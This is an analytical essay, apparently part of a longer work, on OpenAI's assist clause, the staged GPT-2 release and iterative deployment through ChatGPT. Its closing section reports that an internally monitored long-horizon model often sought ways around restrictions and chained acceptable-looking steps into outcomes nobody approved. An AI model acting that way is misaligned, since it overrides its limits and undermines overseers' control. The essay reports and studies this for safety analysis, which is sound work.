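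OpenAI's founders had once tried to estimate something close to a rival's chance of success. In February 2016, Musk thought DeepMind's chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. Sutskever gave no probability, but replied that machines still lacked several abilities, including applying what they had learned in one area to another, and that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing. By Musk's estimate, DeepMind would have been a serious competitor but would not have met the condition that OpenAI later suggested.

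Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ by decades in 2026. One forecaster might give it a 70% chance of arriving by late 2028, while another expects it around 2050 and gives it only a 5% chance by late 2028. If a rival has a 50% chance of being first, its chance of success by late 2028 is 35% on the first forecast and 2.5% on the second. Neither exceeds 50%, so OpenAI should keep competing on either forecast. If the rival's chance of being first is 80%, its chance of success is 56% or 4%, so OpenAI should assist it on the first forecast but keep competing on the second. Averaging the two gives 30%, which leaves OpenAI free to keep competing. Agreement about timing therefore matters most when one lab has a large lead.

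Someone could argue that a rival has already met the condition, most obviously Anthropic, whose founders made safety central to its work. The argument holds only if AGI is likely within two years, Anthropic counts as value-aligned, and either Anthropic has a commanding lead or the looser reading of "success" applies. The companies' commercial fortunes show little sign of a commanding lead. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion in April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's. The looser reading makes the argument considerably stronger, because Anthropic would not have to be ahead at all. OpenAI could still reject the argument by choosing a later forecast for AGI.

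### Who would judge and enforce it

OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and it would lose money by deciding that one did. It could therefore play down its competitors to avoid standing down. But it could also exaggerate them to attract investment and staff, and Musk told his colleagues in 2016 that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

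Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the history of this provision in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Money now depended on identifying AGI, and the Charter's definition was too vague for that purpose. According to press reports that Willison quotes, the companies agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to be the end of the provision.

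Microsoft and OpenAI had lawyers and a strong financial interest in defining AGI, but they tried a profit figure and then a panel before giving up on AGI as a milestone. They only had to recognise AGI once it existed, whereas the assist clause requires OpenAI to forecast it two years ahead and to judge a rival's values. OpenAI has neither a profit figure nor a panel for deciding when the clause applies.

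Enforcement is somewhat stronger than it was in 2018. OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. An attorney in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions the state had obtained. But the promise would be legally binding only if OpenAI put it in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it has not done. Not For Private Gain, whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee from the Charter's period, asked the company to disclose how it would carry out the promise.

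The restructuring also affected who might decide whether OpenAI stands down for a rival. A safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. If standing down counts as a safety or security question, the directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders. However, almost all of them also sit on the non-profit's board, and the agreement does not fully define the committee's powers.

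Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not test the promise, because neither of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, concerned assistance to a rival. His lawyer did argue that OpenAI's leaders had failed to prioritise safety as its founding charter required (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). An advisory jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and the judge accepted its verdict as her own and dismissed the claims (KTVU, *Live updates*).

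A defender of the assist clause could answer that OpenAI offered the two-year trigger only as a typical example. In 2018 nobody could have written detailed terms without knowing the rival or the system it was building, so leaving them to later agreements was sensible. A public promise can also influence a company even if no court can enforce it, because employees and regulators can ask why it isn't being kept. This defence was more convincing when the rivals were hypothetical. By 2026 OpenAI knew its main competitors and could have published the standards by which it would assess them.

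### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, the day before the new agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI published another statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman repeated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but did not define AGI or mention the promise to assist a rival. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a broader shift of emphasis, from the long-term risks of AGI to the power that AI companies already have.

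Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that they had sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". The reason for cooperating would be an unsolved problem rather than, as in the Charter, a rival's likely success. OpenAI would not need to forecast AGI or identify a leader, and it could work with a project that did not meet the Charter's standards. But Altman said only that he expected this and did not commit OpenAI to it, and companies that collaborate on one problem can still compete elsewhere.

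Altman also called for society to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", a strategy he traced to OpenAI's worries about releasing GPT-2. If AI arrives level by level and people adapt to each in turn, it is hard to say at which level a lab should stop competing. In 2018, the assist clause required both gradual progress, so that OpenAI could see AGI coming, and a finish line. By 2026, OpenAI's picture of gradual progress left little room for a finish line. Altman still expected surprises and thought the behaviour of AI systems would become increasingly difficult to predict.

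The new principles did not formally replace the Charter, which the attorneys general had required OpenAI to adopt only six months earlier and which was still on the company's website in August 2026. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles changed, but he did not explain how the new ones related to the old. A rival deciding whether it could spend six months on tests would not know which document to rely on.

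### Slowing the whole field

By September 2026 leading developers were asking for restraint across the industry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd once one had grasped how serious the stakes were.

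Later that week Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that labs admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

These proposals address the danger that led OpenAI to write the assist clause, a late race that leaves no time for safety. The clause has one lab stop so that another can take its time, whereas a pacing agreement would slow all the labs, so nobody would have to identify the leader or decide whether it deserves help. The agreement would also apply when the leading lab was careless, while the Charter leaves OpenAI free to race in that case. But any lab that refused to join could gain on the others. Christiano had given a similar warning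 in 2016 about deliberately limiting AI systems.

Evaluators inside the labs would give OpenAI some of the information it needs to judge how close a rival is. Altman had suggested a similar role for regulators in 2015, in the essays that Amodei read in draft. The evaluators would still need an agreed way to measure progress, but they could compare each system with the one before it without deciding which one counted as AGI.

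The assist clause works only if progress happens to be gradual enough to give warning, whereas labs that agree on pacing can try to make the steps smaller by raising their inputs more slowly. If a small increase in inputs can still take a system across a threshold, slower growth gives researchers more time before the jump, but evaluators may see no sign of it beforehand.

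## The staged release of GPT-2 and the dispute over what it assumed

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld most of a new language model called GPT-2. It quoted its Charter from ten months earlier, in which it had said it expected to publish less. It then released the model in steps over nine months, starting with the smaller versions. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had been so cautious because it used to think AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who took part in the release, replied that this idea had nothing to do with the caution.

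### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a few lines, it could continue them for a page or more. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, reproduces GPT-2's response to a prompt about the discovery of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 credited the discovery to a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. According to OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

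The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI at first released only the smallest of four versions, and it withheld the training data and training code. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI said about the decision |
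|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Larger versions could produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the largest version, and many others could already train something similar. |
| August | 774 million | Research with partners had made OpenAI more cautious in general, but it expected to release the largest version in a few months. |
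| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Readers found it only slightly more credible than the previous version, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. |

(OpenAI's earlier posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and announced no later stages. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, saying that the pauses would give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and see the effects of each release. It also gave selected partners access to the two largest versions, and published about 250,000 samples from each version at each of several settings, so that outsiders could study text from models they could not download.

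OpenAI had trained all four versions before it released any of them. The staged release therefore differed from iterative deployment, in which a lab releases each system to real users and learns from it before building or releasing the next. Because the largest GPT-2 already existed, OpenAI and its partners could test it directly, and their tests would have shown a jump in ability between one size and the next before the public had the model.

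The tests could not show how strangers would use the largest version of GPT-2, so OpenAI had to watch how people used the smaller versions and assume that they would use the largest in much the same way. If GPT-2 became useful to propagandists only at 1.5 billion parameters, months without misuse of the smaller versions would have been falsely reassuring. This part of the plan relied on a modest form of the continuity assumption, limited to four sizes of one model.

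### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people about text from different sizes of GPT-2 and calculated a credibility score out of 10 for each. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Each increase in size roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the second raised the score less than a third as much as the first. OpenAI said the small gain made it more inclined to release the largest version.

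A survey can measure so small a gain only if enough people take part. If 200 people had rated each version, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of 0.2. The first gain, 0.65, would be clearly real, but the second, 0.19, could be due to chance, or the true gain could be twice as large.

In an earlier Cornell study, which OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign probably would. The result therefore reflects what a person could do with GPT-2's help, which is more relevant to misuse than the quality of an average sample.

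OpenAI also trained a detector to distinguish the largest version's output from text on the web. It was right about 95% of the time, though accuracy depended heavily on the method used to sample words from the model. Text from larger versions was harder to detect, and OpenAI expected that trend to continue in future models.

A detector with 95% accuracy is of limited use when few posts are machine-written. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector is right about 95% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it would also flag 49,500 posts by people, so people would have written 84% of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, that share would fall to 9%. OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and recommended combining detection with human judgment and information about where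 a text came from.

A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each. Automatic detectors were not very accurate on this text, but the centre found that they could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a model to generate it. This showed that extremists could misuse GPT-2, but not that any had done so or that it would have helped them much.

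OpenAI monitored how people were using GPT-2 and found some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The monitoring also took place before the largest version was public, so it gave only indirect evidence about the model OpenAI was deciding whether to release.

OpenAI had chosen its partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, recommended that a neutral third party decide who gets early access in a staged release. Otherwise people might think that auditors risked losing access if they published unflattering results.

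### The critics and the replicators

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. One joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a test of predicting Wikipedia text by 0.8 points. Others suspected a publicity stunt. According to Shevlane, such suspicions are hard for a lab to avoid, because to justify withholding a model it has to say that the model can do something new, and other researchers will hear that as a claim to scientific credit. GPT-2's methods were fairly ordinary, but the quality of its text was new.

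Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, also argued for openness, telling Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger because researchers could not then develop defences before attackers built their own models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the research group fast.ai, made a case for release without claiming to settle the matter. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* took the other side, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make, at a time when people relied on social media more than ever.

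The most practical objection was that withholding GPT-2 would achieve nothing because others could replicate it. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that some researchers could, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

Zellers's team published a similar model, Grover, in late May. They had trained it to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They held back the largest version but sent it to researchers who asked. In August two graduate students at Brown University put a model the size of the full GPT-2 online. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but one of them thought a patient person could have trained such a model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published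 a slightly larger model.

Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, a conversational AI company, trained its own GPT-2 and said it would release nothing bigger until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, although it thought OpenAI was overestimating the risk. Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large and published the code but not the trained model. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed public access to a comparable model by four to seven months.

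In November OpenAI said it was completing the release as planned to give the field a test case, even though others had released larger models since August. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. OpenAI was therefore responding partly to its loss of control over the timing, not only to the evidence it had collected. The delay could still have been useful, since its original aim was to gain time.

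A developer that releases a model in stages also has to keep the unreleased parts from leaking. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image generator. Its developer offered access through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked within 12 days.

### Three accounts of the reasons

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to see the development of AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a lab could only practise for the moment by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example. By 2025, it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to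 make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

Brundage disputed this history within days in posts on X, which Nolan (2025) quotes in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said the release of GPT-2 had been "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of this had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

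Altman gave a third account in his April 2026 statement of principles. He wrote that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2 because it was unsure how the model would affect society. He called this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

| Account | Why OpenAI was cautious | How this relates to iterative deployment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | It expected AGI to arrive suddenly and was practising for it | OpenAI later replaced one approach with the other |
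| Brundage, 2025 | Not because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly | The release was an early case of it |
| Altman, 2026 | It was unsure of the effects on society | The release led OpenAI to discover it |

Altman thus agrees with OpenAI's 2025 post that the caution was excessive, but the motive he describes is much closer to Brundage's account.

### What OpenAI wrote in 2019

OpenAI's public explanations from 2019 support Brundage on the main point. None of its four announcements that year mentions takeoff or a sudden arrival of AGI, and Solaiman and colleagues discuss misuse and publication norms. The February post suggested that performance would keep improving with more computation and data, which sounds more like an expectation of steady progress. The Stanford report, written in 2021 before anyone was arguing about this history, says OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare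 for misuse and let society adapt.

However, OpenAI said that it was also practising for later systems. In February it called its decision an experiment, argued that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with the question of what to publish, and expected its concerns to grow over time. In November it hoped the test case would help the developers of "future powerful models". OpenAI's 2025 account is therefore right that the release was partly practice for later systems, but in the 2019 documents OpenAI did not connect that practice with a belief in discontinuity.

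Shevlane's interviews make the same distinction clearer. Cameron told him that withholding GPT-2 mattered both because of possible misuse and as "a symbolic thing". Cameron said that progress was rapid and would get faster, so if researchers did not start changing their publication norms while it still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. This resembles the "outsized caution" that OpenAI described in 2025, but Cameron's reason was that norms take years to change while AI improves quickly, which would hold equally well if AI improved smoothly.

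The worry about GPT-2 itself also seems to have been sincere. Cameron remembered colleagues asking OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018, and generating convincing fake news about Theresa May and Brexit while waiting in an airport. OpenAI's staff also wanted to shape the discussion before Google released something similar. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model.

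In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it, though his model later turned out to be much worse. OpenAI's policy staff explained how people might misuse it, but did not fully persuade him. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who had co-written the 2018 paper on amplification, then changed Leahy's mind at once with a purer version of the case for practice. He said that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm, but that it was important to have a norm of letting labs take their time, because the builders of much more powerful systems would need time to make them safe.

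This argument works whether AGI arrives gradually or suddenly, because a habit of caution can survive a jump in capability. Measurements of how well detectors recognise GPT-2's prose would probably not remain useful after such a jump. OpenAI practised the procedure and also spent nine months studying the model. Anyone who expected AGI to arrive suddenly would therefore have had good reason to practise the procedure, but less reason to study the model for that long.

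Some indirect evidence supports OpenAI's version. In 2016, replying to an essay about a hard takeoff, Sutskever argued that OpenAI should gradually become less open, and in 2017 he thought AGI might appear overnight. He also co-wrote the February 2019 post with six others. So a worry about sudden progress may have influenced the policy that OpenAI first applied to GPT-2. But in 2016 Sutskever described the danger that someone unscrupulous would use published research to build unsafe AI, while the danger in 2019 was fake news and spam. OpenAI's leaders also held different views of AGI, and in 2015 Altman was unsure whether progress would be sudden.

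Brundage and OpenAI may also be describing different parts of the episode. OpenAI's 2025 post refers to when it "initially didn't release" the model, and in February 2019 it had announced no further stages. Brundage describes the whole nine months. From May onwards, OpenAI's stated aims were very close to those it now gives for iterative deployment, so its 2025 post is misleading in contrasting that approach with the GPT-2 release. But Brundage's "100% consistent" is too strong, because OpenAI was releasing versions of a model it had already finished and was not using each one to decide how to build the next. Altman's word "discovering" fits this sequence fairly well, though OpenAI's 2019 announcements don't use the term "iterative deployment".

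The public documents can't establish what each person involved privately believed. Brundage was there and co-wrote several of the 2019 documents, so his testimony deserves considerable weight, but he can speak with certainty only about his own reasons. The OpenAI employees whom Shevlane quotes spoke before the dispute began and had no stake in it, but they are few and pseudonymous. Internal messages from late 2018 and early 2019 would be better evidence than either.

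Whether the worry was misplaced, as Altman claimed, is partly a separate question. GPT-2 seems to have done little harm, but that doesn't show that checking was a mistake. Suppose a lab delays ten models, each with an independent 10% chance of doing serious damage if released immediately. Each delay has a 90% chance of looking unnecessary, but the chance that at least one of the models would have done serious damage is about 65%.

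Brundage's main concern was how OpenAI would use its version of the story. He thought the 2025 post put the burden of proof on people who worried about a model, so that the company could keep releasing unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That standard would be hard to justify even if progress were continuous. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a lab releases models often and changes little between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's next systems would change so little.

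## Iterative deployment from the GPT-3 API to ChatGPT

In June 2020, seven months after it published the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI began offering the next model in the series, GPT-3, as an online service. It never published the model. Over the next two and a half years it offered a programming model (Codex), an image generator (DALL·E 2) and a chatbot (ChatGPT) in much the same way. By September 2022 OpenAI was calling its approach iterative deployment. The approach depends on gradual progress, because OpenAI has to learn something from each system that applies to its successor.

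### Selling access instead of publishing the model

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another over a network. A customer's program sends text to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and send back the answer. The customer never receives the model's parameters, or weights, so OpenAI can monitor how people use the model, add a filter, replace the model with a better one or close an account.

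A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone who downloads them can copy them, run them privately and retrain them to remove the safeguards. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can ask people to delete their copies but can't force them to. With an API, the developer can repair the model or switch it off for everyone. It still can't recall what the model has already written, and it loses control if someone steals the weights.

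In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights. OpenAI also could not predict how people would use GPT-3, so widening access over time felt "inherently safer" than publishing a model it could not take back.

OpenAI started with a private beta and reviewed every application before it went live. Reviewers considered how open-ended and risky the application was, and who would use it. They were most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

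### How the loop works

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the process after nearly two years of practice. It runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI tests a model for risks before release.
2. A small group of users gets access.
3. OpenAI monitors them, limits how much they can generate, and runs pilots of riskier uses.
4. When it finds a failure, it changes the model, the filters or the rules.
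5. It admits more users and carries the lessons over to later models.

DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, went through these stages within six months. The details below come from Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) and two later OpenAI announcements, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) and *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

| 2022 | Who could use it | Safety measures at that stage |
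|---|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | OpenAI asked users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | It had improved its text filters and its automatic detection of violations. |
| July | A further million people, invited over several weeks | It rejected uploads of realistic faces and had made its filters more accurate. |
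| September | Anyone who signed up | It had strengthened the filters again and built new ways to detect misuse. |

### Four conditions for safety

Iterative deployment makes AI safer only if each system is a small step beyond the last, its harms are recoverable, developers can detect its failures, and the lessons apply to later systems. For each condition, OpenAI's record from 2020 to 2022 includes cases where it held and cases where it failed.

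Some steps between models were large. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and a user could set it a new task by showing it a few examples. Nine months of studying GPT-2 could reveal only some of the ways people would use such a model. OpenAI partly compensated for this by giving only a few users access to GPT-3 at first.

ChatGPT was a small technical advance that brought a huge increase in use. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and built it from a model that had finished training early that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told *Forbes* that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yet OpenAI released it to the public immediately and for free, without the waitlist it had used for DALL·E 2. According to an account quoted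 by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not know that OpenAI had launched it. A test of the model's capability would not have predicted the increase in use, because much of it came from making an existing kind of model easy to use.

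Many of the harms in this period were recoverable. By March 2022 OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, some of them to send spam promoting dubious medical products. Closing an account stops the spam, though it can't help a reader who has already bought the product. OpenAI couldn't cut off access to other developers' models. In August 2022, while OpenAI was still admitting people from the DALL·E waitlist, Stability AI published the weights of a rival image generator, Stable Diffusion. VentureBeat described it and other competitors as more accessible. Once the weights were public, nobody could withdraw the model, and people blocked by OpenAI's filters could use it instead.

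Running the model on its own computers also helped OpenAI see failures. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with Codex, malicious software, but it found a much wider range of misuse, including the medical spam and people role-playing racist fantasies. If it had published the weights, it might never have known. Wrong answers were harder to notice. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible answers that were wrong, and it asked users to report problems and ran a contest for the best feedback. But people who don't know the answer to a question often can't tell that a fluent reply is false, so many of these errors would go unreported. Effects on society were even harder to see. OpenAI knew that its models had displaced some jobs and created others, but not the net effect.

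Some lessons did carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI credited its experience with GPT-3 and Codex for many of ChatGPT's safeguards, and RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because people had written long misleading articles by hand for older influence operations. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts spreading misleading material might be the greater risk. Iterative deployment thus corrected a mistaken safeguard that had done little damage.

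For iterative deployment to work, lessons from the first users must also apply to later ones. By May 2022, DALL·E 2's early users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, there would have been at most about 450 confirmed violations. In September, when people were making 2 million images a day, the same rate would have meant up to 300 a day. OpenAI trusted the early users, so later users may have broken the rules more often, and neither figure includes violations the detection system missed. At 1,000 new users a week, OpenAI could have admitted only about 9,000 people between the May and July announcements. Inviting a million more therefore raised the number of users about a hundredfold, a much larger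 increase than any before it.

OpenAI applied the loop to releasing models more than to building them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's launch. Lessons from ChatGPT's use came too late to affect that training, but they could affect the tests and adjustments OpenAI made before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. This order is reasonable if a model can do serious harm only after release, but a lab would need the lessons before building a model that could be dangerous during training or internal testing.

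### The first full statement

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by Sam Altman that was the company's first full statement of its iterative deployment policy. Altman wanted OpenAI to deploy increasingly powerful systems and gain experience operating them, because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one".

Altman gave two justifications. The first was that the lab would learn about its systems. By deploying less powerful versions first, OpenAI hoped to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". He added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without experience. The second was that society would have time to adapt. People could see what AI does well and badly, change how the economy works and pass laws while the stakes were still fairly low.

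The two justifications depend on different kinds of gradual progress.

| How AI advances | What the lab learns | How well society can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps, years apart | Most lessons apply to the next system | People have years to adjust |
| Small steps, weeks apart | Lessons apply if the lab can study each system in time | Laws and jobs can't keep up |
| Small steps for years, then a large jump | Lessons may not apply to the most dangerous system | People have had a warning, but from much weaker systems |

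Learning from deployment depends on the continuity assumption, because the lessons apply only if the next system is similar enough. Progress can still be fast, provided the lab has time to study each system before moving on. Adaptation requires calendar time, which smooth progress does not guarantee.

A lab can also provide some of the gradual change that society needs by releasing intermediate models. If it trains five models, each 10 points better than the last on some test, and releases them all, the public sees five steps of 10 points instead of the single 50-point step it would see if the lab released only the fifth. This approach requires that the intermediate models exist. If a single training run produces the whole 50-point gain, the lab can restrict how people use the new model, but it has no intermediate models to release.

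Altman preferred a gradual transition, but the essay gives little argument that progress will be gradual. He called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and thought that progress might continue at the rate of the previous decade. But he thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition began slowly, he expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly". On this forecast, labs and governments would have the least time to learn and adapt when mistakes would do the most harm. He proposed that AGI developers coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

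Altman also wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The harms he named included helping malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. He did not specify what evidence would show that the balance had shifted, who would decide, or what OpenAI would do instead.

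### Whether release uses up the time it gives

Some critics thought that ChatGPT had already accelerated the race. A popular product shows rivals that a market exists and persuades investors to pay for larger models. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

This objection applies to both justifications. An earlier release gives society more time to adapt only if it speeds up the field by less than the delay it avoids. Suppose a lab can release a chatbot now or in three years, and transformative AI is ten years away if it waits. Waiting would give the public seven years with chatbots before transformative AI arrives. Releasing now would give them ten years, minus however much the resulting competition speeds up progress. If the release brings transformative AI forward by four years, the public has only six years to adapt, and alignment researchers have four fewer years to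 work.

Nobody has measured ChatGPT's effect on the pace of AI well enough to put numbers into this calculation. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI argued that wider use would bring more and better research, decentralize power and let more people contribute ideas. In its 2025 account of its approach to safety, OpenAI added that the steady growth in models' usefulness was an advantage for safety. It called ChatGPT's release a Rorschach test because people's view of it depended on whether they expected AI progress to be continuous. That doesn't answer the objection about racing, because someone who expects continuous progress can still think that ChatGPT sped it up.

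Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring, months before ChatGPT appeared, and by its own later account decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic could still study the model before then, so a lab can learn from a system without releasing it. But it could not learn how millions of strangers would use Claude, which is what had surprised OpenAI about GPT-3. Holding Claude back delayed the public release of such a chatbot by only a few months, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

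### The commercial explanation

OpenAI also needed money. In March 2019 it set up a company whose investors could earn a limited return, because it did not expect to raise enough as a non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. When the API appeared the following year, The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses.

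OpenAI's choice of an API is weak evidence of its motives, because an API lets a company both charge for access and control misuse. Its decisions to review customers' applications and admit DALL·E users slowly are better evidence because they delayed revenue, although a company worried only about its reputation might have done the same.

OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for the API and argued that products would fund its mission. It also argued that safety and profit often go together. For example, it had developed InstructGPT for long-term alignment research, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original GPT-3. But OpenAI acknowledged that safety and profit would not always go together, because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, which would reduce its immediate profits.

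A profitable policy can still be right, so the commercial motive matters mainly because OpenAI itself decides when the balance of benefits and harms has shifted, and would lose revenue by deciding that it has. OpenAI also decides when the assist clause applies, and has a similar incentive to decide that it doesn't.

### Failures that nobody can learn from

Developers can correct a mistake only if it leaves someone able to do so. In MIRI's 2025 response to OpenAI, a staff member argued that if an experiment might kill everyone, "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway". People already have relevant evidence, such as the extinction of many large animals around the time humans reached their part of the world. The response also argued that a company building something it can't yet control should have to show that the system is safe before going ahead.

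OpenAI answers that it studies weak systems to avoid having to learn the same lessons from a catastrophe. In 2025 it wrote that if a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. It also conceded that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

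The disagreement depends on whether milder versions of the worst failures appear first, as a clumsy attempt at deception might come before a successful one. Gradual progress in capability makes such warnings more likely, but Pan and colleagues showed with their traffic controllers that it does not guarantee them.

### The loop inside the lab

By 2026 some of OpenAI's models could work for hours or days without help, and the company was finding serious failures in them before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one such model, which OpenAI had let staff use under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It also took series of actions in which each step looked acceptable but the result was something nobody would have approved.

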